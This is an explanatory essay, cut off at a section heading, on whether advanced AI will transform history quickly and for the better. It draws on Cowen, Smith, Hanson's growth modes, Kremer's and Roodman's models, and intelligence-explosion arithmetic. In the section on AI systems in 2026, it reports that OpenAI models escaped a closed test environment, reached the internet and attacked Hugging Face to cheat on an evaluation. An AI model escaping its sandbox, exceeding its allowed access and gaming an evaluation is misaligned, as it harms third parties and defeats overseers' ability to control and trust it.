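# Will advanced AI abruptly change the course of history, and will the change be good on balance?

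## The prediction and its separate claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that normally takes human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. Some economists, philosophers and AI developers predict that more advanced systems will change economies and societies suddenly, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or beyond it. Many also say that societies are not ready for this, and some expect the benefits to exceed the harms anyway. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that such a transformation could happen much faster than the Industrial Revolution did, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

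### Cowen's argument

In March 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, put the whole prediction into a short essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He begins by observing that, for longer than he has been alive, the United States has dominated much of the world, which kept most Americans relatively safe, and technology has not changed radically. He writes that Americans have lived in a bubble "outside of history", except for those who are old enough to remember the Second World War or were drafted for Korea or Vietnam.

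He argues that AI ends the technological calm. He leaves open whether American dominance will end too, which depends on what happens in Ukraine and Taiwan. He calls the period after the calm "moving" history and thinks hardly anyone is ready to live in it. He expects panic, disorientation and large swings in people's fortunes, but he also expects the good to outweigh the bad by a considerable margin. That forecast covers only the end of technological calm, not the end of American dominance.

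Cowen compares advanced AI to the printing press. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen thinks it played some part in Europe's wars of religion. He says anyone redoing world history would still choose to have it, but he is judging five centuries later, and the people who lived through those wars had no say in that judgment.

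Cowen argues from the same history that nobody can foresee what AI will bring any better than people at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels could foresee what would follow. He applies this to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many researchers see such a risk in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Rather than argue with their scenarios one at a time, Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusts long arguments that end in doom. Destruction is simple to describe, he argues, but the many adjustments that hold a society together are hard to picture in advance, so a person who reasons for long enough about an unknown future will drift towards pessimism. He still supports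 work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and has funded some of it.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that society cannot stay on the ground, because the old stasis is ending anyway and the only choice is whether the upheaval comes with benefits. He says AI offers cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks and, he hopes, a somewhat longer period of American leadership. He sees no prospect of international cooperation, so waiting would risk letting China shape the technology. He also doubts that a civilisation too timid to accept more intelligence would survive. He concludes that society should "take the plunge" and thinks it already has.

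Much of Cowen's argument depends on the step about stasis, which is weaker than it looks. The technological calm is ending because of AI, so it might last if governments could agree to hold AI back, although Cowen briefly mentions biomedicine as another possible source of radical change. He rules this option out because he believes governments cannot agree, which is a judgement about the diplomacy of 2023. His optimism also fits poorly with his view that nobody can foresee the outcome. He needs a separate reason to expect a good one, and he relies on the general benefits of more intelligence and on how fire and printing turned out.

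### Whether radical change had already begun

The economics writer Noah Smith objected to the opening premise within a day. On Twitter, Smith (2023) called the essay very good but said people had been living with truly radical technological change "for over a decade now". He made the full case later that year in *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime*, on his blog Noahpinion, and reposted it in early 2026.

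Smith's evidence is how daily life has changed since 1990. Dating apps have overtaken friends and work as the way couples meet. Satellite navigation has almost ended the experience of getting lost, which people had tried for millennia to avoid by building landmarks, drawing maps and naming roads. Anyone can find out in seconds what once required a library or a knowledgeable neighbour. He thinks people don't notice how much has changed because each year differs so little from the one before.

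An observation by the economist Paul Krugman, which Smith quotes, counts against this. The family that owned Krugman's kitchen in 1957 lived much as its owners did in 2011, while a family in 1918 kept its food cold with blocks of ice from a horse-drawn wagon. Productivity statistics also suggest a slowdown. Economists often gauge technological progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, and this growth has been slower since about 1973. Smith answers that TFP also reflects education, demography and how readily people move to where the work is. It also misses things nobody pays for, such as online-only friendships and being watched, which add nothing to output.

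Cowen finds recent decades calm because he looks at what the economy produces, while Smith sees large changes in how people spend their days. If Smith is right, today's adults have already adapted to one radical change, mostly without noticing, so general panic is less likely when AI brings the next one. His objection does little to weaken Cowen's forecast for AI itself, which Smith largely shares. Cowen was writing about most Americans, but a Chinese citizen of his age has lived through the Cultural Revolution and one of the fastest industrialisations on record.

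### Speed, scale, preparation and net effect

Cowen's essay combines four claims, none of which follows from the others: change will come fast, it will be very large, people are unprepared, and the good will exceed the bad.

A technology can spread quickly without changing much. Within two years of the first mass-market generative AI product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code), whereas personal computers reached 20% in three years. But most of those adults used it seldom. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts total use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures date from August 2024, early in the technology's spread.

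Electricity, by contrast, brought a large change slowly. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains were hard to find in productivity statistics. Factory owners got little out of electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line. They then had to find new ways to organise, hire and train their workers.

Cowen himself now expects something closer to the electric pattern. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He writes that compounding would make the world very different after a few decades, though many people would notice little from year to year. An economy growing at 2.5% a year instead of 2% would be about 22% larger after forty years. That is a large gain, but it is more modest than his wording suggests and far short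 of an Industrial Revolution. In remarks to *The Economist*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen says he expects delay because stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter more, from energy supply to regulation.

Forecasters who say AI will have a "large" effect can mean very different things. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it starts with much room for improvement, eventually spreads widely, and has many uses and many effects beyond them, as steam engines and computers did. "Transformative AI" is a stronger term, which the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out that electricity greatly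 changed daily life but did not by itself change civilisation that deeply. They also describe a narrower kind of transformation, using the example of nuclear weapons, which changed warfare and the relations between great powers even though neither they nor nuclear power became a general-purpose technology. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity is therefore predicting much less than one who compares it to the Industrial Revolution, and one who compares it to nuclear weapons may not be making a claim about economic growth at all.

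Small changes can also catch people unprepared. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The testers had not caught this flaw, and hospitals suffered the consequences. The episode was neither sudden on a historical scale nor beneficial.

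Smith's example, satellite navigation, has probably done more good than harm, even counting his worry that phones now let companies and governments track their owners. It arrived over years, and people needed little preparation for it. Whether a larger change is good on balance is harder to settle, because the answer depends on whose welfare counts and over what period. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that in past industrialisation, workers often lost their livelihoods before the benefits became widespread. The same change can therefore be bad for one generation and good for its grandchildren. A change that was fast, vast and unprepared for could also end in extinction. Cowen would then be right on those three claims but completely wrong that the change would be good on balance.

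### AI systems in 2026

AI agents now carry out tasks without a person directing each step. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems match or exceed the average person at reading comprehension, PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. When Smith reposted his essay early in the year, he added that AI had radically changed the whole software industry within a few months. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a closed testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, noted that the models were still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could shut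 them down.

Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. The Free Press, which republished Cowen's essay in 2023 as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, described AGI as AI that nobody can tell apart from human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities that psychologists test in people, each worth a tenth of the score. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems would have to be scored separately. Another common definition requires a single system that can do every economically valuable task. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the set of valuable tasks changes, because automation makes some tasks cheap and people turn to others. Hendrycks and colleagues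 say that their score does not predict automation. AGI by their definition could arrive well before any large economic change, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses.

### The main positions

Effective accelerationists, who have a following in Silicon Valley, want fast and unconstrained AI development because they expect it to solve the world's problems. They hold the purest form of the rapid-and-good view. Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, also foresee an age of unequalled flourishing, but they expect it to come with a crisis over what it is to be a person.

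Others also expect rapid change but fear the result. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes the best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project. In it, AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China then enter an arms race. *We Must Act Now* shares some of the worry about speed but leaves open whether the change will be good on balance.

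Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that the change from AI would be enormous but would feel gradual. He wrote that the take-off had already started, and that people would get used to each new wonder and come to expect it. "Singularity" usually means a point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and progress becomes impossible to predict, but Altman describes one that happens gradually. He also considers AI doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month, which fits poorly with the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the default outcome is clearly not fine and accused Altman of reassuring readers anyway. By July 2026 Altman was saying on a podcast that the singularity had arrived and would be "hugely positive".

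Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a normal technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, which Altman's "gradual" might also suggest, but their reason is different. Better AI methods have to become products, firms and institutions then have to reorganise around those products, and each stage can only happen so fast. They think this would hold even if research on AI methods sped up without bound. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout, and think the idea of superintelligence, as its proponents usually describe it, is incoherent.

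These camps disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AGI will be built. O'Neill and colleagues compared published forecasts for the world economy, which range from a slight gain through explosive growth to human extinction, and attributed most of the spread to this assumption. AI researchers generally assume that AGI will be built, while most economists do not. Agreement on this point would narrow the dispute over speed and scale, but it would do much less to resolve whether the change will be good, since effective accelerationists and people who fear extinction already agree that very powerful AI is coming.

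## Past accelerations in economic growth

Economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, when farming spread and again when industry did, and hardly anyone foresaw either change. This is one argument for expecting that growth could abruptly speed up again, and it does not depend on any date for AGI. Several writers think AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration. A few economists have tried to estimate from historical growth data how large it might be and when it might come.

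### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to measure the earlier accelerations by fitting curves to estimates of total world output over the past two million years. He assumed that output usually grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval, and that very rarely a faster mode of growth takes over. Three modes were enough to fit the estimates closely.

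| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |
| A further jump of similar size | 0.026 to 0.044 years (1.3 to 2.3 weeks) | 144 to 246 times |

The last row divides 6.3 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would multiply its output by several million in a year if nothing stopped it. Hanson calls such numbers fantastic, but points out that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic to people who lived before them. He also considers a much slower new mode that doubles output every two years. Even if it lasted twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would be over in forty years.

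The weakest number in the table is the doubling time of 6.3 years, which implies growth of nearly 12% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists the economy's successive doublings. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, and later ones took 20 years or more. Hanson explains the difference by saying that the world is still in the middle of a slow transition to the industrial mode, which in his model becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. If the starting doubling time were 20 years instead, the same jump would give an economy that doubles every one to two months.

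Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponential curves, which fits the past almost as well as the model in the table, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. In this second model, the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 years to four years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is very fast but below the 30% that forecasters often use to define explosive growth. So two models with nearly the same fit can differ about a hundredfold in the next doubling time they predict.

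The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. If the current mode lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or foraging did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also checked how well his models would have predicted the century after 1900 using only data up to that year. The sum of exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold, and the model he prefers predicted only 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. In his May 2000 draft, Hanson wrote that a dramatic change within a century was likely, but in the abstract of his December revision he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one. The weaker claim seems about right, since there have been only two past transitions.

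### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Hanson's curves describe the jumps but do not explain them. The economist Michael Kremer had already proposed a mechanism for accelerating growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer began with the fact that a technology costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population will produce more inventions, and all of its members can use them. Kremer added Thomas Malthus's assumption that in poor societies better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. A larger population then produces more inventions, which allow the population to grow further.

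The mathematics is short. Let p be the population and A the level of technology. Technology grows in proportion to the number of possible inventors:

(dA/dt) / A = g p

Here g is research productivity per person. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds a little less output than the last. Total output is A p^α, with α below 1, and output per person is A p^(α−1). Population grows until output per person falls back to a fixed subsistence level, which makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two assumptions together gives Kremer's growth equation:

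(dp/dt) / p = k p, where k = g / (1−α)

Under exponential growth the right-hand side would be a constant. In Kremer's equation it rises with the population, so the growth rate itself keeps growing. Starting from a population p₀, the solution is:

p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − k t)

The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(k p₀), when the population becomes infinite. This happens because the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 32 years, the next ones take 16, 8 and 4, and infinitely many fit into 64 years. Those numbers are close to the real ones for 1960. The world then had 3.0 billion people, and Kremer's statistics imply about 0.52 percentage points of annual growth for every billion, so the formula gives an infinite population in about 2023.

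Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the general case, in which a quantity increases at a rate proportional to itself raised to some power. A power of one gives exponential growth, while with any power above one, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In Kremer's simple equation, the power is two.

Kremer's historical evidence is better than his outlandish formula might suggest. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073% a year until 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. He also found something close to a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and so presumably the most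 people to begin with, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or bone needles, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the chance of getting all five regions in this order would be 1 in 120. But five cases are very few, and the regions differed in more than size.

### Why the acceleration of population stopped

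Kremer's simple equation assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but people can have only so many children. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, output per person starts to rise. At first, richer families have more surviving children. Beyond some level of income they have fewer, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and partly because parents invest more in each child's education. Population growth then falls even though technology is still improving. The fuller version of Kremer's model includes this demographic transition, and for plausible parameter values it settles into steady growth instead of reaching infinity.

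In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced, apparently as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026 that date is weeks away, but the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to the researcher David Roodman in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

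Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy dates the break in Kremer's loop to the late nineteenth century. Until then, extra output led to a larger population, which helped produce still more output and ideas. Afterwards, extra output raised incomes instead, and capital and technology could not keep growth accelerating without a matching rise in the number of workers. The loop could restart if extra output could fund more researchers in some other form, so economists who study explosive growth ask whether AI can substitute for human researchers.

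### Roodman's projection

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a statistical model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his equation, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power B, with further terms for depreciation and for random events such as plagues and wars. If B is zero, growth does not depend on size, and if B is one, the relation is as steep as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman's best estimate was 0.55. Leaving the other terms aside, this means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would fit into a finite time.

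Roodman ran the fitted model thousands of times from the same starting point to generate alternative histories. In one, economic growth exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, though he jokes that this is worth little.

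He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but starting from the economy of 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. On this path the world would produce $500 trillion of goods and services in 2037, ten times as much as in 2007. An earlier fit in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gave 2052, plus or minus ten years.

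Roodman's 1 in 10^69 is the chance that the economy avoids an explosion if his equation is correct. The calculation allows for random events and for imprecise estimates of the numbers in the equation, but the forecast is far more likely to fail because the equation itself is wrong.

But his equation has a basis in ordinary economics. The standard growth model, which won Robert Solow a Nobel prize, reaches a steady rate of growth because it takes the growth of technology as given. Roodman makes technology depend on investment too. Suppose an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling its labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling its technology as well doubles output again, to four. The larger output pays for enough investment to triple every input in the next generation, which raises output ninefold to 36. Growth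 in such a model accelerates unless the economist builds in a steady rate. Roodman finds that output can explode even when ideas are getting harder to find, because a richer economy can spend more on looking for them.

The model fits worst in the period that matters most for comparisons with AI. Roodman tested how well it predicted each figure for world output using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so nineteenth-century growth looks like a break with the past rather than part of a smooth curve. Since 1990, growth has been slower than predicted.

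Infinite output is impossible. Roodman thinks the infinity means that his equation stops being accurate sometime before 2047, because something it leaves out begins to matter. For example, new inventions take time to spread, but in the equation they spread instantly. He also ran a version in which economic activity uses up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output might soar, plunge or do some of both. This is a much weaker claim than that output will become infinite in 2047, and the evidence supports it better.

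### Weak data and two ways to read them

Nobody measured output in the ancient world. Roodman's first figure, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is an estimated four million people multiplied by $400 each, a conventional value for bare subsistence. Before about 1800, nearly all the growth in such figures is growth in estimated population. For most of the period after 10,000 BC, Kremer and Hanson both rely on the same book, by the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, so their results are not independent. McEvedy and Jones defended their numbers by writing "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often", acknowledging that some were guesses.

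The evidence for earlier periods is even thinner. Hanson based the start of his foraging mode on two population estimates, one for about two million years ago and one for between a million and half a million years ago. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he described the data on foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor". The 246-fold speed-up in the table above, which is one of only two jumps between economic modes, depends on these data.

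Kremer has a reasonable defence against part of this criticism. If historians had guessed the population of some century too low, growth over the following period would look too fast, and a small population would seem to have led to rapid growth. Such random mistakes would hide the pattern he found. His defence works less well against shared assumptions that affect many estimates at once, though he argues that McEvedy and Jones mostly had a different theory in mind from his. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman acknowledged that with data this bad, "fancy math" might give no more insight than verbal debate.

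The same figures are also consistent with either growth that accelerated along one smooth curve, with farming and industry as small deviations from it, or growth rates that stayed steady for long periods and then jumped. Hanson found that a hyperbola fitted his data much worse than his modes did, with an average error of 10%, and that it reached infinity in 2004. But his models had eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. Roodman's smooth curve fits a shorter period very well but fits the nineteenth century poorly. The possible errors in the record are too large to show which account is right.

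If growth follows a smooth curve, it should already be speeding up, so several decades of disappointing growth count against that view. Hanson's version, in which history consists of separate modes, is consistent with steady growth until the next jump. This makes it harder to refute but also less useful, since it gives almost no warning of when a jump will come.

### The pace of the Industrial Revolution

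Neither earlier transition was sudden for the people who lived through it. Growth sped up over many generations, and no single generation saw the whole change. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output that took 600 years (ending in 1570), 200 years (1765), 100 years (1860) and 40 years (1900).

Output per head rose even more gradually. Kremer reports that its growth rate went from 0.5% a year to 2% a year over the course of the nineteenth century. At 0.5%, average income rises by 22% over a working life of forty years. At 2% it more than doubles. Part of the reason for the slow start appears in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, which describes a long stage between Malthus's world and the modern one. Technology and total output were already growing faster in this stage, but the population was growing too and absorbed much of the gain. (How workers lived in those decades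 is a separate question from average output.)

Hanson's estimates support this. His preferred model estimates how abruptly each mode replaced the last. Industry replaced farming very gradually, probably because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. Farming replaced foraging much more abruptly, since the two competed for the same land. But that change was abrupt only relative to an economy that took centuries to double, and farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before they became dominant.

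Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as a model for abrupt change therefore needs a further argument. Hanson argues that a faster growth mode would also take over faster, because the speed of the transition depends on the new mode's own doubling time. In his illustration, a new mode adds 6% to the growth rate in 2041, when people first notice it. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. His reasoning is sound if the economy really would double in weeks under the new mode. Without that assumption, the historical record contains two enormous changes, neither of which happened within a few years.

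### Claims of inevitability

Arguments about the next acceleration in growth often depend on how people read history rather than on what they know about AI. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, studied these assumptions by asking why people believe AGI will transform society, setting aside whether it would be good or bad. They call the believers "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and they divide each camp into a strong and a weak version.

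Strong transformationalists think the change is bound to come. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that any single technology eventually levels off but argues that new technologies take over from old ones, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider a transformation likely but not certain. Weak skeptics also extrapolate long trends but expect them to flatten. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range predictions about technology. Fisher and Severini put the economist Daron Acemoglu close to this group because he deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

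In their view, the camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle. The first is whether intelligence is possible without a biological brain, and whether anyone could recognise it. The second is how much of the past is relevant, since Kurzweil finds his trend in the whole history of the universe while most academics distrust anything so broad. The third is how technology will progress. Progress accelerates if new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles, holds steady if they arrive at the same rate, and stalls if obstacles arrive faster.

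Evidence can address some of these questions better than others. Kremer's loop needs useful ideas, and the growth equation is the same whether or not a machine that produces them is "really" intelligent. Economists can also measure parts of the path of technology. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years as evidence against the transformationalists. Roodman's result weakens that inference, because growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find if spending on research rises fast enough. Whether spending will rise that fast is uncertain, but it is an ordinary economic question.

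Fisher and Severini put the burden of proof on the transformationalists. Anyone who says AGI is on the horizon has to argue that machine intelligence is feasible, that long historical patterns will hold and that technology will keep advancing exponentially, and anyone who calls the outcome inevitable has to be certain of all three. This objection is strong against Kurzweil but much weaker against Hanson, who writes about what follows if old patterns continue, or Roodman, who doubts his own equation. Skeptics who predict a levelling-off also bear a burden of proof. Theodore Modis, a longtime critic of Kurzweil, fitted one of his levelling-off curves to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

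Believing that AGI is inevitable can also help bring it about. Companies and governments that are sure someone will build it have a strong reason to build it first. Cowen's claim that society cannot stay on the ground is open to this objection, since restraint looks hopeless partly because so many people believe it is.

The historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast more than a century ago. In 1904 he used the doubling rate of coal output to measure technological progress in general and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

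Adams's failure is good evidence against forecasts that take one measure of progress, treat its past growth as a law, and use it to predict a date a century ahead. Coal turned out to be a poor measure of technology as a whole. Because a quantity that doubles at fixed intervals never reaches infinity, he also had to assume that the intervals would keep getting shorter. But his wrong date does not show that growth cannot accelerate. World output doubled in the 40 years up to 1900, shortly before he wrote, and it doubled in just the 15 years up to 1975. Growth kept speeding up for decades, as he expected, but he wrongly assumed that it would never slow down.

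## How automated research could speed up change

AI might restart Kremer's loop between people and ideas. If software can do research, a society can turn extra output into extra researchers by buying more computers.

The process would start with AI systems taking over tasks that human researchers do today. This would increase total research effort, so both AI and other technologies would improve faster. The better AI would then do more research, and the process would repeat.

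In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine which surpassed every person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that the explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or progress may be delayed by the need for something the machines cannot supply themselves, such as chips. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

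### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that relates the speed of progress to research effort:

(dA/dt) / A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If effort grows at a steady rate, technology ends up growing λ/β times as fast. This ratio, r, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

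In the ordinary economy S no longer rises with A, but in AI research it can. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. On a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens when S rises in proportion to A:

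(dA/dt) / A = k A^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant that includes the stock of computers. If λ is larger than β, r is above one and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below one, the growth rate falls and the acceleration fades.

Suppose λ is 0.75. If β is 0.5, r is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes 16% less time than the one before. If β is 1, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19% more time.

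| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if r is 1.5 | Months needed if r is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Third | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 24.0 |

In the first case, software becomes 32 times as efficient in a little over three and a half years. In the second, the same gain takes more than seven years, and the next doubling will be slower still. Automation helps in the second case too, since with a fixed number of human researchers each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, but it doesn't help enough to keep progress from slowing.

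Most inventions are far below the threshold. Xerox's engineers could use the company's own photocopiers after 1959, which perhaps helped them design the next model slightly faster, but any such effect died out almost at once. AI software may be an exception. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software efficiency. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at about one, which is the threshold. Because these estimates are so close to the threshold, small errors in them could change whether the equation predicts an explosion or a slowdown.

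### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI could compress a hundred years of technological progress into ten even if it never sets off an accelerating cycle of self-improvement. If the century of progress after 1925 had taken ten years, people would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

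Their calculation starts from trends in early 2025. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs, in which a model learns from data. Better algorithms were also cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends made the largest training runs effectively more than ten times larger every year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was also falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, a million tokens (fragments of words) from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, the same number from a better model cost about four cents.

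Companies were also increasing their computing power for running models about 2.5-fold each year. If they used all of these gains to run more copies, the number of AI workers would grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort, which is about 4% a year.

That number compares rates of growth. It doesn't measure how much research AI does now, and a huge percentage increase in a tiny contribution is still tiny. The comparison begins to matter at what the authors call parity, when AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. They think parity is likely within two decades, and their decade of rapid progress begins only once it is reached.

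They then work out how much extra effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Across the economy, technology improves by about 1.25% a year while research effort grows by 4%, which fits the equation above with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Progress ten times as fast therefore needs effort to grow by 40% a year. To reach that pace immediately, effort must also jump about 21.5-fold at the start, because 21.5 raised to the power 0.75 is ten. Ten years of 40% growth then multiply effort by about 29. The calculation therefore already allows for steeply diminishing returns, since research effort has to rise about 620-fold in total (21.5 × 29) for technology to advance ten times as fast.

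In the paper's conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from growing and there is no self-sustaining loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and computing power for running models doubles each year. Over ten years, efficiency grows about 10,000-fold and computing power about 1,000-fold, which together increase research effort about ten-million-fold. By the paper's equation, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the present rate.

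Thinking is only part of research, so they raise the requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories and experiments. In the text, they compare this with a ten-billion-fold increase in the cautious case, which would exceed the requirement by a factor of a million. But the entries in their table for that case multiply to only ten million, which reduces the margin to a factor of a thousand.

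Even this scenario may overstate progress, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at nearly the usual pace after training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence, from work by Hans Gundlach and others, that much algorithmic progress so far helps mainly with larger training runs. If algorithms stopped improving when training runs stopped growing, only the 1,000-fold rise in computing power would remain. That would still meet the simple test's threshold of 600 but not the stricter test's threshold of 10,000.

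Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest advances in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower ones in particle physics and drug development. They answer the objection that some fields would be slow by saying that overall progress depends on the average. The arithmetic is right, but a century's worth of average progress that came mostly from mathematics and software would change daily life much less than the last century's progress did, which also included penicillin, jet aircraft and synthetic fertiliser.

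### Factories that build factories

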